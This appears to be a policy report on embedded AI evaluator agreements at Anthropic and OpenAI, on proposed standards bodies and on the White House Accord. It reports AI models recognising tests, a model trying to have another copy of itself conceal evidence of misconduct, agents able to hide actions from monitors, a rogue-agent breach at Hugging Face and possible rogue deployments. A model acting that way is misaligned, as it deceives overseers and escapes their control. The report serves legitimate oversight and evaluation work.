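### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators can keep test questions secret so that models do not learn them in training. Scale AI did this with DualChem, a 600-question chemistry test that it developed with CAISSI and published in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

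Keeping a test secret cannot stop a model from recognising it as a test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, and OpenAI's system card for Astra has a section on models that reason about how they will be graded. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass any public standard and still be dangerous in use.

METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI had detected and reported this, because OpenAI would probably notice more serious misbehaviour too. METR would worry more if future models seemed much better behaved, as they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misconduct.

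According to METR, ordinary tests before release cannot show whether a model has become safer or merely better at hiding. Telling the two apart requires deep access to the lab's internal systems. OpenAI gave METR information about internal incidents, but no common standard required it to. A standard that prescribed only tests would miss this evidence, so standards should also cover how labs monitor the models their own staff use and which incidents they must show to evaluators.

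## The agreements labs have signed with their evaluators

In October 2026 Anthropic opened its internal systems to METR, which thinks evaluators need such access to tell a safer model from one that is better at hiding. A month later OpenAI signed narrower agreements with METR and three other evaluators. The chief executives of both labs had promised outsiders access like an employee's, but no standard defined what that meant, so each company negotiated its own terms.

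### Anthropic's three tiers of access

Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal tools roughly comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. They can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without its approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of a model's architecture. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, lists the same three categories as off limits to METR, so the redactions presumably cover information its staff come across despite that restriction.

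METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it does not reveal the withheld text. Suppose METR found that a monitoring system had failed and traced the failure to an unusual feature of the model's design. Anthropic could not remove the finding, but it could probably remove the explanation. METR could then tell readers that something was missing and that it disagreed with the redaction. Readers would know about the failure but could not judge whether the redaction was justified. Such disputes are likely because, as a person familiar with the talks told Reuters, information that a lab considers vital intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

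Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who study alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend), according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch. Open conversation can reveal problems that METR would not have known to ask about.

So far only METR has these rights. Anthropic is building a three-tier system, with METR alone in the highest tier. Evaluators in the middle tier will see less than METR but, like METR, can publish without approval and challenge redactions publicly. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

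SecureBio, which published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. It is in the lowest tier, so Anthropic keeps a veto over an outside review of one of the most severe risks. Some findings about weapons are dangerous to publish, but a right to redact would be enough to remove the dangerous details. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after the review.

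The position of Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is less clear. In September Anthropic promised its evaluators access "comparable to an employee's" but had not settled the details, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. The evaluators' work was to include red teaming, tests of safeguards and alignment assessments. By mid-October Anthropic described all its evaluator partnerships except the one with METR as at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights than METR had.

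Staffing limits what METR can do with its broad access. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and notes that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners with rotating staff. His objection doesn't cast doubt on any problems METR finds, but it would weaken a finding of no serious problems.

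### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave. Depending on the assessment, the evaluators get some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in its training). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord.

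The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's. OpenAI's agreement with METR concerns reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task.

| Lab and evaluator | Subject and length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | No approval needed; redactions in listed categories, which METR can dispute publicly |
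| Anthropic, SecureBio | One chapter of a risk report | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve |
| Anthropic, Faculty | Red teaming, safeguards and alignment | More limited than METR's | More limited than METR's |
| OpenAI, METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
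| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Whether models undermine human control; four months | Agreed models, data and periods; approved staff contacts | Two reports; OpenAI can redact; statements by staff need confirmation or independent proof |
| OpenAI, Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks | A handful of models; selected tests and transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
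| OpenAI, Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Models' internal workings | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some public findings |

Apollo Research will send six people to study subversion, which its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment, or the controls on them. They will examine whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

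Apollo will get relevant code and data, along with the results of reinforcement learning runs, including available records of the model's reasoning and the rewards it received. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. OpenAI agreed not to withhold anything merely because it could look bad.

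The most unusual term allows Apollo to publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo could publish this if OpenAI confirmed it or if Apollo found the gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions.

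The rule has a sensible purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or repeat a rumour. But independent proof requires records, and OpenAI gives Apollo access only for agreed claims, models and periods. If the week in question fell outside the agreed period, Apollo would probably need OpenAI to confirm a failure the company might prefer to keep quiet.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An employee not on the list therefore cannot discuss a problem with Apollo in confidence. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and have a process for getting statements from the company about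 things they learn informally.

Transluce will check how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in a task's scoring. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If Transluce asks for more access during the pilot, OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

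Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information". That phrase could cover nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns, whereas Anthropic's agreement with METR lists narrower categories. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also say publicly whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

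OpenAI will give Transluce at least one model that it uses only internally, but Transluce also cannot publish results about such models. This restriction may leave a larger gap, because the Hugging Face breach happened during an internal test, and the public report could omit the kind of model that most needs outside scrutiny. The committee will receive the unredacted findings and could act on them, but outsiders would have little way of knowing whether it should have done more.

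METR's pilot with OpenAI covers a single reinforcement learning run, the company's largest so far. METR will look for misbehaviour in the run, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, and can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed to a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not agreed on the assessment's scope, according to OpenAI's announcement, quoted by thezvi.

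Goodfire's work resembles consulting more than auditing. Its researchers will use the company's own software to analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make safety improvements. The work may well make the models safer, but public reporting is a secondary aim. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

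### The dispute over employee-like access

In October METR published a proposal for alignment assessments that shows how much access an evaluator would like. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to disclose redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, it wanted evaluators to have access comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions, including access to code and infrastructure. Mother Jones reports that this would include training code and the company's simulation tools. The aim was to find the worst outcomes that a developer's AI agents could plausibly cause.

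Anthropic's terms come fairly close to METR's proposal, although they exclude model architecture, which may conflict with METR's wish to see training code. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its assessment with METR is "less expansive than what METR outlines", because METR proposes a broad survey of misalignment. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, and gave the Hugging Face breach as its example.

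A large reinforcement learning run is a reasonable place to start, because training that rewards results can also reward cheating, and studying one run closely may reveal more than looking briefly at ten. But METR cannot infer from one run how agents behave elsewhere in the company, or whether staff respond properly when the agents misbehave.

Critics found the four agreements far narrower than Altman's September pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. She valued interviews because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed.

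thezvi made a more fundamental criticism, that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An evaluator could complete all the agreed work on a training run without finding out whether OpenAI had obeyed its own rules when it decided to release the model. Transluce's planned second assessment, of about eight weeks in early 2027, may cover part of this gap because OpenAI intends to share how test results influence its release decisions.

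OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations. It expects to deepen these relationships over time and share what it learns to help establish good practice across the industry. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's assurance work, said it was already giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The follow-up with Transluce supports the claim that access will grow, although Transluce says the details are not final.

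The lack of a standard can explain why the two labs' agreements differ, but not why OpenAI's are narrower, because Anthropic had no standard either when it gave METR broad access a month earlier. Anthropic had also resisted at first, and a person familiar with its negotiations told Reuters that the company had recently become more open. OpenAI could still offer better terms later, but neither company was required to offer them.

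The evaluators have acknowledged limits on their access. Transluce says its access "is not comparable to “employee-level” or “employee-like” access". Apollo insisted on the right to explain publicly what it could not examine, which it calls "meta-transparency". Apollo may already have used that right. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo considered the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. The article quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If that is accurate, Apollo may be unable to answer its question about models in internal use.

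### The three dismissals at OpenAI

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the investigators. The ostensible reason, according to thezvi, was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Thezvi did not judge whether the dismissals were justified.

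The former employees drew attention to OpenAI's treatment of outside evaluators. Mikita Balesni recalled that in the week he left, auditors were negotiating with the company over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the talks were needed when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

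Both accounts could be true. Employees may have broken a confidentiality rule at a time when OpenAI was also narrowing what outsiders could learn. Even if the dismissals were justified, they may make other staff reluctant to speak openly to evaluators. An agreement can reduce this fear by stating what employees may share and protecting those who share it, as the researchers had asked in their public letter in September.

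### What earlier agreements kept from the public

Evaluators have only recently gained the right to publish without a lab's approval. In October, METR (2025) published a review of how OpenAI had tested whether someone could retrain its gpt-oss-120b model to exceed the company's danger thresholds. METR made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI's guidelines determined which were in scope. Under a nondisclosure agreement, METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account of the work.

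METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), appeared the same month. Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. METR read drafts with and without redactions, obtained more non-public evidence in writing and in conversation, and found the redactions justified on balance (METR, 2025). Both the report and the review changed several times during the exchange. This probably improved the report, but it also meant that METR helped to shape the argument it was judging.

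In March 2026 METR (2026) again read a complete risk report, this time about Claude Opus 4.6, and assessed the redactions against four criteria. In May it reviewed a section on automated AI research that contained no redactions but relied heavily on evidence Anthropic had not published, including internal tests and a survey of how staff used the model. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not examine whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. A rule that covers only redactions thus lets a lab keep evidence from the public by never putting it in the report.

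In February and March 2026, METR also tested the same kind of risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored the models. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one covering all four. The public report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also found that the agents could not yet make one that would be hard to shut down.

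None of the companies could veto the public report, which was an improvement on earlier agreements. But each could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether any company besides the four named in the report took part and then left because it expected an unfavourable result. This is the same problem as hidden ratings, except that here a company could stop the evaluation before there was a result to hide.

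Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had also affected smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. It sometimes omitted an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stood by its conclusions, but a customer or regulator would have learned little from the report about which of the four companies had the weakest safeguards.

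### Two investigations at OpenAI in summer 2026

The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach was more like an accident investigation than an audit, because it was meant to explain how the agents behaved, not to judge OpenAI against written criteria. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days on site over three visits. OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

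The investigators relied on AI agents for much of the analysis because there was so much material. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that researchers also lacked good ways to understand what many agents were doing when they worked together. OpenAI could have made the volume of material more manageable by giving the investigators more days on site, but no amount of time would have solved the second problem.

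A second project at OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August, tested whether agents could evade the company's internal monitoring. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who could read OpenAI's code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not checked the fixes.

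OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose any redactions. Readers of the summary therefore could not tell whether a topic was missing because it was harmless, irrelevant or removed. METR and Redwood expected greater transparency in future, and the agreements with Apollo and Transluce let the evaluators explain how redactions affect their conclusions.

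The summary came out on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. Some delay is reasonable when a report describes a weakness that an attacker could use. In September OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that include time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A fixed deadline would protect the public better than an open-ended delay, since the company would have to finish the repairs or explain why it needed longer.

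Labs also have some reason to worry about secrets. Reuters reported that companies fear evaluators might take confidential knowledge to a competitor. During the monitoring project the researchers used OpenAI devices that never left the building, and OpenAI's November protocols cover disclosure of conflicts and "cool off periods". In 2026 attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems, though its *Updates* says METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. These risks justify strict rules on devices and data, but not letting a lab suppress a finding that reveals no secret.

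### Who pays the evaluators

METR, which takes no fees from the labs, said in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It planned to pay for the work at Anthropic with its own money.

Critics still doubt METR's independence even though it takes no fee. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and others have pointed to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it accepts no money from the companies' executives either. Personal ties create less dependence than a contract the client can cancel, but they could still make an evaluator more sympathetic. Outsiders who distrust METR have little reason to be reassured by Anthropic's decision to choose it.

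Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI for their pilot. OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides devices and a temporary workspace. These contributions are hard to avoid because OpenAI's models and internal data have to stay on secure systems, but they let the company limit how many tests the evaluators can run. An agreement could reduce this dependence by guaranteeing a minimum amount of computing power before the work begins.

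Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it wants common pools or governments to fund evaluations in the long term. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Accenture can work for other AI developers and Anthropic can hire other evaluators, so neither depends entirely on the other. But Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses, so it would lose more than an evaluation fee if the relationship ended.

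On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter on what makes an evaluator independent. They wanted evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies and to accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture's work for Anthropic appears to fail the first condition, even if its evaluation fee is fixed. METR and Transluce fit the letter's rules on payment much better, but they depend on donors, who may not fund enough evaluators to cover every lab.

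### What the agreements have delivered so far

The new arrangements had produced few public results by early December 2026. Transluce planned to start its six weeks at OpenAI that month, and Apollo's four-month pilot will run into 2027. On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, covering misalignment in high-stakes settings and automated research. Each review examines an argument that Anthropic wrote, so neither is the wider assessment of incidents and safety practices that the October agreement allows.

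Evaluators with access to internal systems have already found faults. Besides the vulnerabilities at OpenAI, a METR researcher found several in Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents during a three-week exercise, which METR reported in March. Both labs invited people to attack safeguards that were in use. These projects are good evidence that labs will agree to thorough technical tests when they expect to benefit from the results, but weaker evidence about how a lab would treat a finding that could delay a product or support a lawsuit.

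Google and Meta took part in METR's spring pilot. According to METR's *Featured Research*, xAI has given METR access to models and free use of them. All three companies signed the White House Accord. None of these arrangements gives evaluators the continuing access that Anthropic has granted METR. METR tentatively planned to repeat its pilot in late 2026, which would be an opportunity to remove the right to withdraw silently.

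An evaluator can also refuse to give a verdict. In February 2026, Apollo Research reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex achieved nearly perfect scores in tests of its ability to sabotage AI research. Apollo's only published finding that day about an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was that Apollo had declined to provide any formal assessment, according to its *Scheming research*. Such a refusal can protect an evaluator from endorsing a model on poor evidence, but it doesn't stop the lab from releasing the model.

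The two labs differ most in what their evaluators can examine. Anthropic has given one evaluator a broad view of the company, while OpenAI has given four evaluators separate, narrower tasks. OpenAI's approach brings in more kinds of expertise, and six Apollo researchers with four questions may examine each question more thoroughly than six METR researchers can examine a whole company. But OpenAI's evaluators may all miss a problem outside the four agreed tasks, even if each does excellent work.

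Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, objected that the company could dictate different terms to each assessor. METR, for example, now works for the public under different terms at Anthropic and OpenAI. If it reported five serious incidents at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, Anthropic might have had more incidents, or METR might have been able to see more of them. A lab that grants broad access can therefore look worse than a competitor that reveals less, so it has a reason to offer narrower terms next time.

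## Common standards drafted by industry and by evaluators

One set of audit terms for every lab would let readers compare METR's findings at Anthropic with its findings at OpenAI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a body that could write such terms, and evaluators and researchers have published their own proposals. As of early December 2026, neither group could force a lab to comply.

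### Hassabis's proposal

Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* in July 2026, while he was chief executive of Google DeepMind. The essay proposed that the United States create a standards body for frontier AI, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) and under federal oversight.

The body would use benchmark scores to decide which models count as frontier, and would update the benchmarks regularly. At first, labs would volunteer their models for review "up to 30 days before release". Once the tests had proved effective, nobody could release a frontier model in the United States unless it passed them. The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and signs that an AI agent deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. If the risks became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

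Labs would help design the first tests, but the body would later build its own and keep the questions secret. This plan uses the labs' knowledge while the body has little of its own, then reduces their influence. Most of the money would still come from industry, because the body would have to hire leading specialists and pay for large-scale testing. Hassabis wanted independent experts and representatives of open-source AI (models whose weights anyone can download) on the board.

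"Up to 30 days" sets a maximum but no minimum. AEF-1 says 20 business days, or four weeks, are often necessary, so only a lab that submitted its model at the very start of the period would leave enough time. The proposal also doesn't specify who would decide that the tests had proved effective, so the voluntary stage could last indefinitely. Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who directs the nonprofit LawZero, called for a precise roadmap to compulsory rules and independent audits of whether companies had met the body's standards.

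Many of the people the body would regulate liked the idea. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, who has generally opposed licensing AI, preferred it to direct government regulation. They gave up little by supporting it, since the first stage would bind nobody. Amodei wanted a federal agency like the FAA that would have the power from its first day to block a model's release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

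A review in the last month before release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face breach. Kahn points out that a rule about commercial release in the United States would also fail to cover a dangerous model that a government developed for its own military.

### How FINRA regulates brokers

FINRA is a private nonprofit funded by its members' fees. It writes and enforces rules for Wall Street, licenses securities professionals, monitors trading for manipulation and resolves disputes, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. Federal law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to join, so a firm cannot leave for a more lenient body and stay in business. FINRA's own staff examine members, and it can fine, suspend or expel them.

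The SEC supervises FINRA. It must approve most new FINRA rules, usually after inviting public comment, and it can amend existing ones. A member that FINRA has punished can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage through a fast-track procedure before the SEC could review the decision. The court was concerned that a private body would exercise government power without supervision. For the same reason, a private AI body with legal power to keep a lab's models off the market would probably need a government agency to supervise it.

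FINRA's public board members must outnumber those from the industry. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that this may not be enough, because the public members can develop conflicts of interest of their own.

Critics say FINRA has been too lenient with the firms that fund it. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, described large brokerages that found it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", but labeled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 firms it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, and it used only public information, so the true number could be lower, but it is unlikely to be zero.

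Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, concludes from the history of finance that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Self-regulation would also be harder in AI than in brokerage. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and can lose one with little effect on its budget. If three labs split the cost of an AI self-regulatory body equally, one departure would remove a third of its income.

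### The planned Standards Authority

The federal version of Hassabis's idea got as far as a draft executive order. In July Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan, developed with help from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, for an AI body under the SEC. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft order did not win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) adds that the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

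The three labs were discussing a standards body before Amodei called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the labs now intended to proceed without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027.

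The Standards Authority still appeared to be only a plan in early December. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article from 2 December, reviews the labs' autumn promises and the White House Accord but mentions no new industry body. Claims that the authority has already opened deserve little weight unless one of the three companies confirms them.

The planned body would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents and accredit auditors. It would also specify how labs should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. In September the working group was still discussing candidates for senior posts and whether the body should run tests itself. Some members doubted that CAISI (now CAISSI), the government's testing centre, had the resources for increasingly complex tests, but nobody had settled how the centre and the new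 body would divide the work.

The table compares these plans with FINRA.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Nearly every brokerage that deals with the public | Nobody at first; later, any developer releasing a frontier model in the United States | Undecided |
| Government role | The SEC approves most rules and hears appeals | Federal oversight, in a form still to be settled | None planned |
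| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | A ban on US release, once the test is compulsory | Not set out |
| Who examines members | FINRA's staff | The body's staff, federal agencies and outside auditors | Outside auditors that it accredits; its own testing is undecided |
| Money | Member fees | Mostly from industry | Not announced |

Under the reported plan, the Standards Authority would write rules, as FINRA does for brokers, but would lack FINRA's powers to enforce them. If it required every member to publish audit reports, a lab that expected a bad report two weeks before a launch could resign. A contractual penalty for leaving could deter this, but the three companies would have to agree to impose it on themselves.

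Even without such powers, the body could do useful work. Accreditation could stop labs from hiring auditors with no relevant skills, if every member agreed to use only accredited ones. Incident reports would help labs check their own models for faults that other labs had found in theirs. Incident reporting is also the task most likely to continue without enforcement, because each lab benefits from what the others report, though a lab with something serious to hide would still have a reason to leave it out.

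The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes limiting the labs' influence by separating three jobs: defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, providing the testing tools, and carrying out the evaluations. AI companies would fund shared tools, for example through MLCommons, an engineering consortium, but not the definitions. Writing definitions takes far less computing power than testing, so governments or foundations could probably afford to fund it.

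Separate funding would not give the body access to models. Labs usually grant access one release at a time, under a nondisclosure agreement, and according to the article, independent evaluators without guaranteed access could test only what they are allowed to see. But guaranteed access to every lab's unreleased models would make the body a prime target for spies, and some of its findings could be national security secrets. An industry body would need government help to protect this material, so the labs may struggle to keep the government out for long.

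### Entry barriers and antitrust law

Smaller AI companies fear that the largest labs will write rules that favor themselves. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who was writing them. According to 李, some people in the industry also worry that the Standards Authority would make it harder for competitors, especially open-source developers, to help shape the standards.

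Compliance also costs small companies a larger share of their revenue. If an audit cost $5 million a year, it would take 0.01% of revenue from a lab that earns $50 billion and 10% from a company that earns $50 million. David Sacks raised this objection to Amodei's plan for compulsory audits in late November, calling the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that big labs can absorb such fixed costs, but that they make no sense for the many small, specialised models that businesses now use.

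Hassabis proposes exempting every model below the frontier, so most start-ups and universities would never need an audit. Safety advocates reply that smaller models can be dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. A threshold therefore has to balance the cost to small developers against the risk from their models. If the founders of the Standards Authority choose the benchmarks, they will also decide which of their competitors must bear that cost. In September the working group did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of assessments, though the standards could apply to them later if their models reached the threshold.

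An exemption can also disadvantage the companies it spares. Hassabis expects the title "Frontier Lab" to carry significant prestige. Customers may prefer labs that have it, and the labs on the working group could be the first to receive it, under benchmarks they helped choose. A board with a majority of outsiders would reduce this risk, and so would giving any developer the right to request an assessment.

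Competitors who agree on common rules can break antitrust law if the agreement restricts competition, so some people in the industry have asked for an exemption or clearer guidance. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), was unsympathetic: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging" (quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

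The labs may not need an antitrust exemption for most of what the Standards Authority would do. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that the law does not prohibit genuine cooperation on safety. In 2014 the department and the FTC announced that companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. A warning about a fault in a model is similar, so Ball's concern about direct exchanges between labs seems manageable if the labs leave out prices, customers and product plans. A lab that wants more certainty can ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a proposed agreement. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the antitrust division, has invited the labs to raise specific concerns.

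The 2014 policy does not settle whether competitors may agree on how fast to develop AI or when to release it. Coordinating the slowdown that Hassabis proposes would be the riskiest activity for a private body. A shared pass mark that delays launches would raise some of the same questions, and a rule that shut out certain auditors or developers could also be unlawful. These risks are a good reason to leave release decisions to a public agency, but labs can still agree on incident reports or minimum access for evaluators.

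### The White House Accord

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan that relies on internal controls and independent audits. The accord has more participants than the planned Standards Authority. They include Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had resisted the draft order and may have found the accord easier to accept because it is voluntary.

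Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company first needs controls that monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers during training and use, and that stop the models from breaking into other systems. An internal team verifies that the monitoring works and fixes any faults. An outside auditor then assesses whether the controls and detection systems work properly. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board reviews the internal and external audit reports and enforces repairs.

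The Accord covers training, so it could have caught the weaknesses behind the Hugging Face breach, unlike a review shortly before release. But every layer except the auditor is part of the company, and the auditor reports to the company's own board. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

The four layers do not define who qualifies as an auditor or when a control is working properly. A lab could satisfy the third layer by hiring METR, but it could also do so by hiring a consulting firm that sells the lab's products or an accountant who has never tested a frontier model. Suppose a lab designed a monitor to catch half of its agents' attempts to break into other systems, and it did. Under the Accord, one auditor could report that the monitor worked as intended, while a stricter auditor could report a serious failure because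 it missed the other half.

Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a professional auditor, argues that the Accord needs rules for auditors. It points out that a credible audit market also keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Auditors who already meet high standards would gain business from such rules, but the argument is sound. A thorough audit takes longer and costs more, and a lab that only has to hire "an auditor" has little reason to pay for it.

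On 3 December the White House met the companies and announced the first deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have its board committee meet by then.

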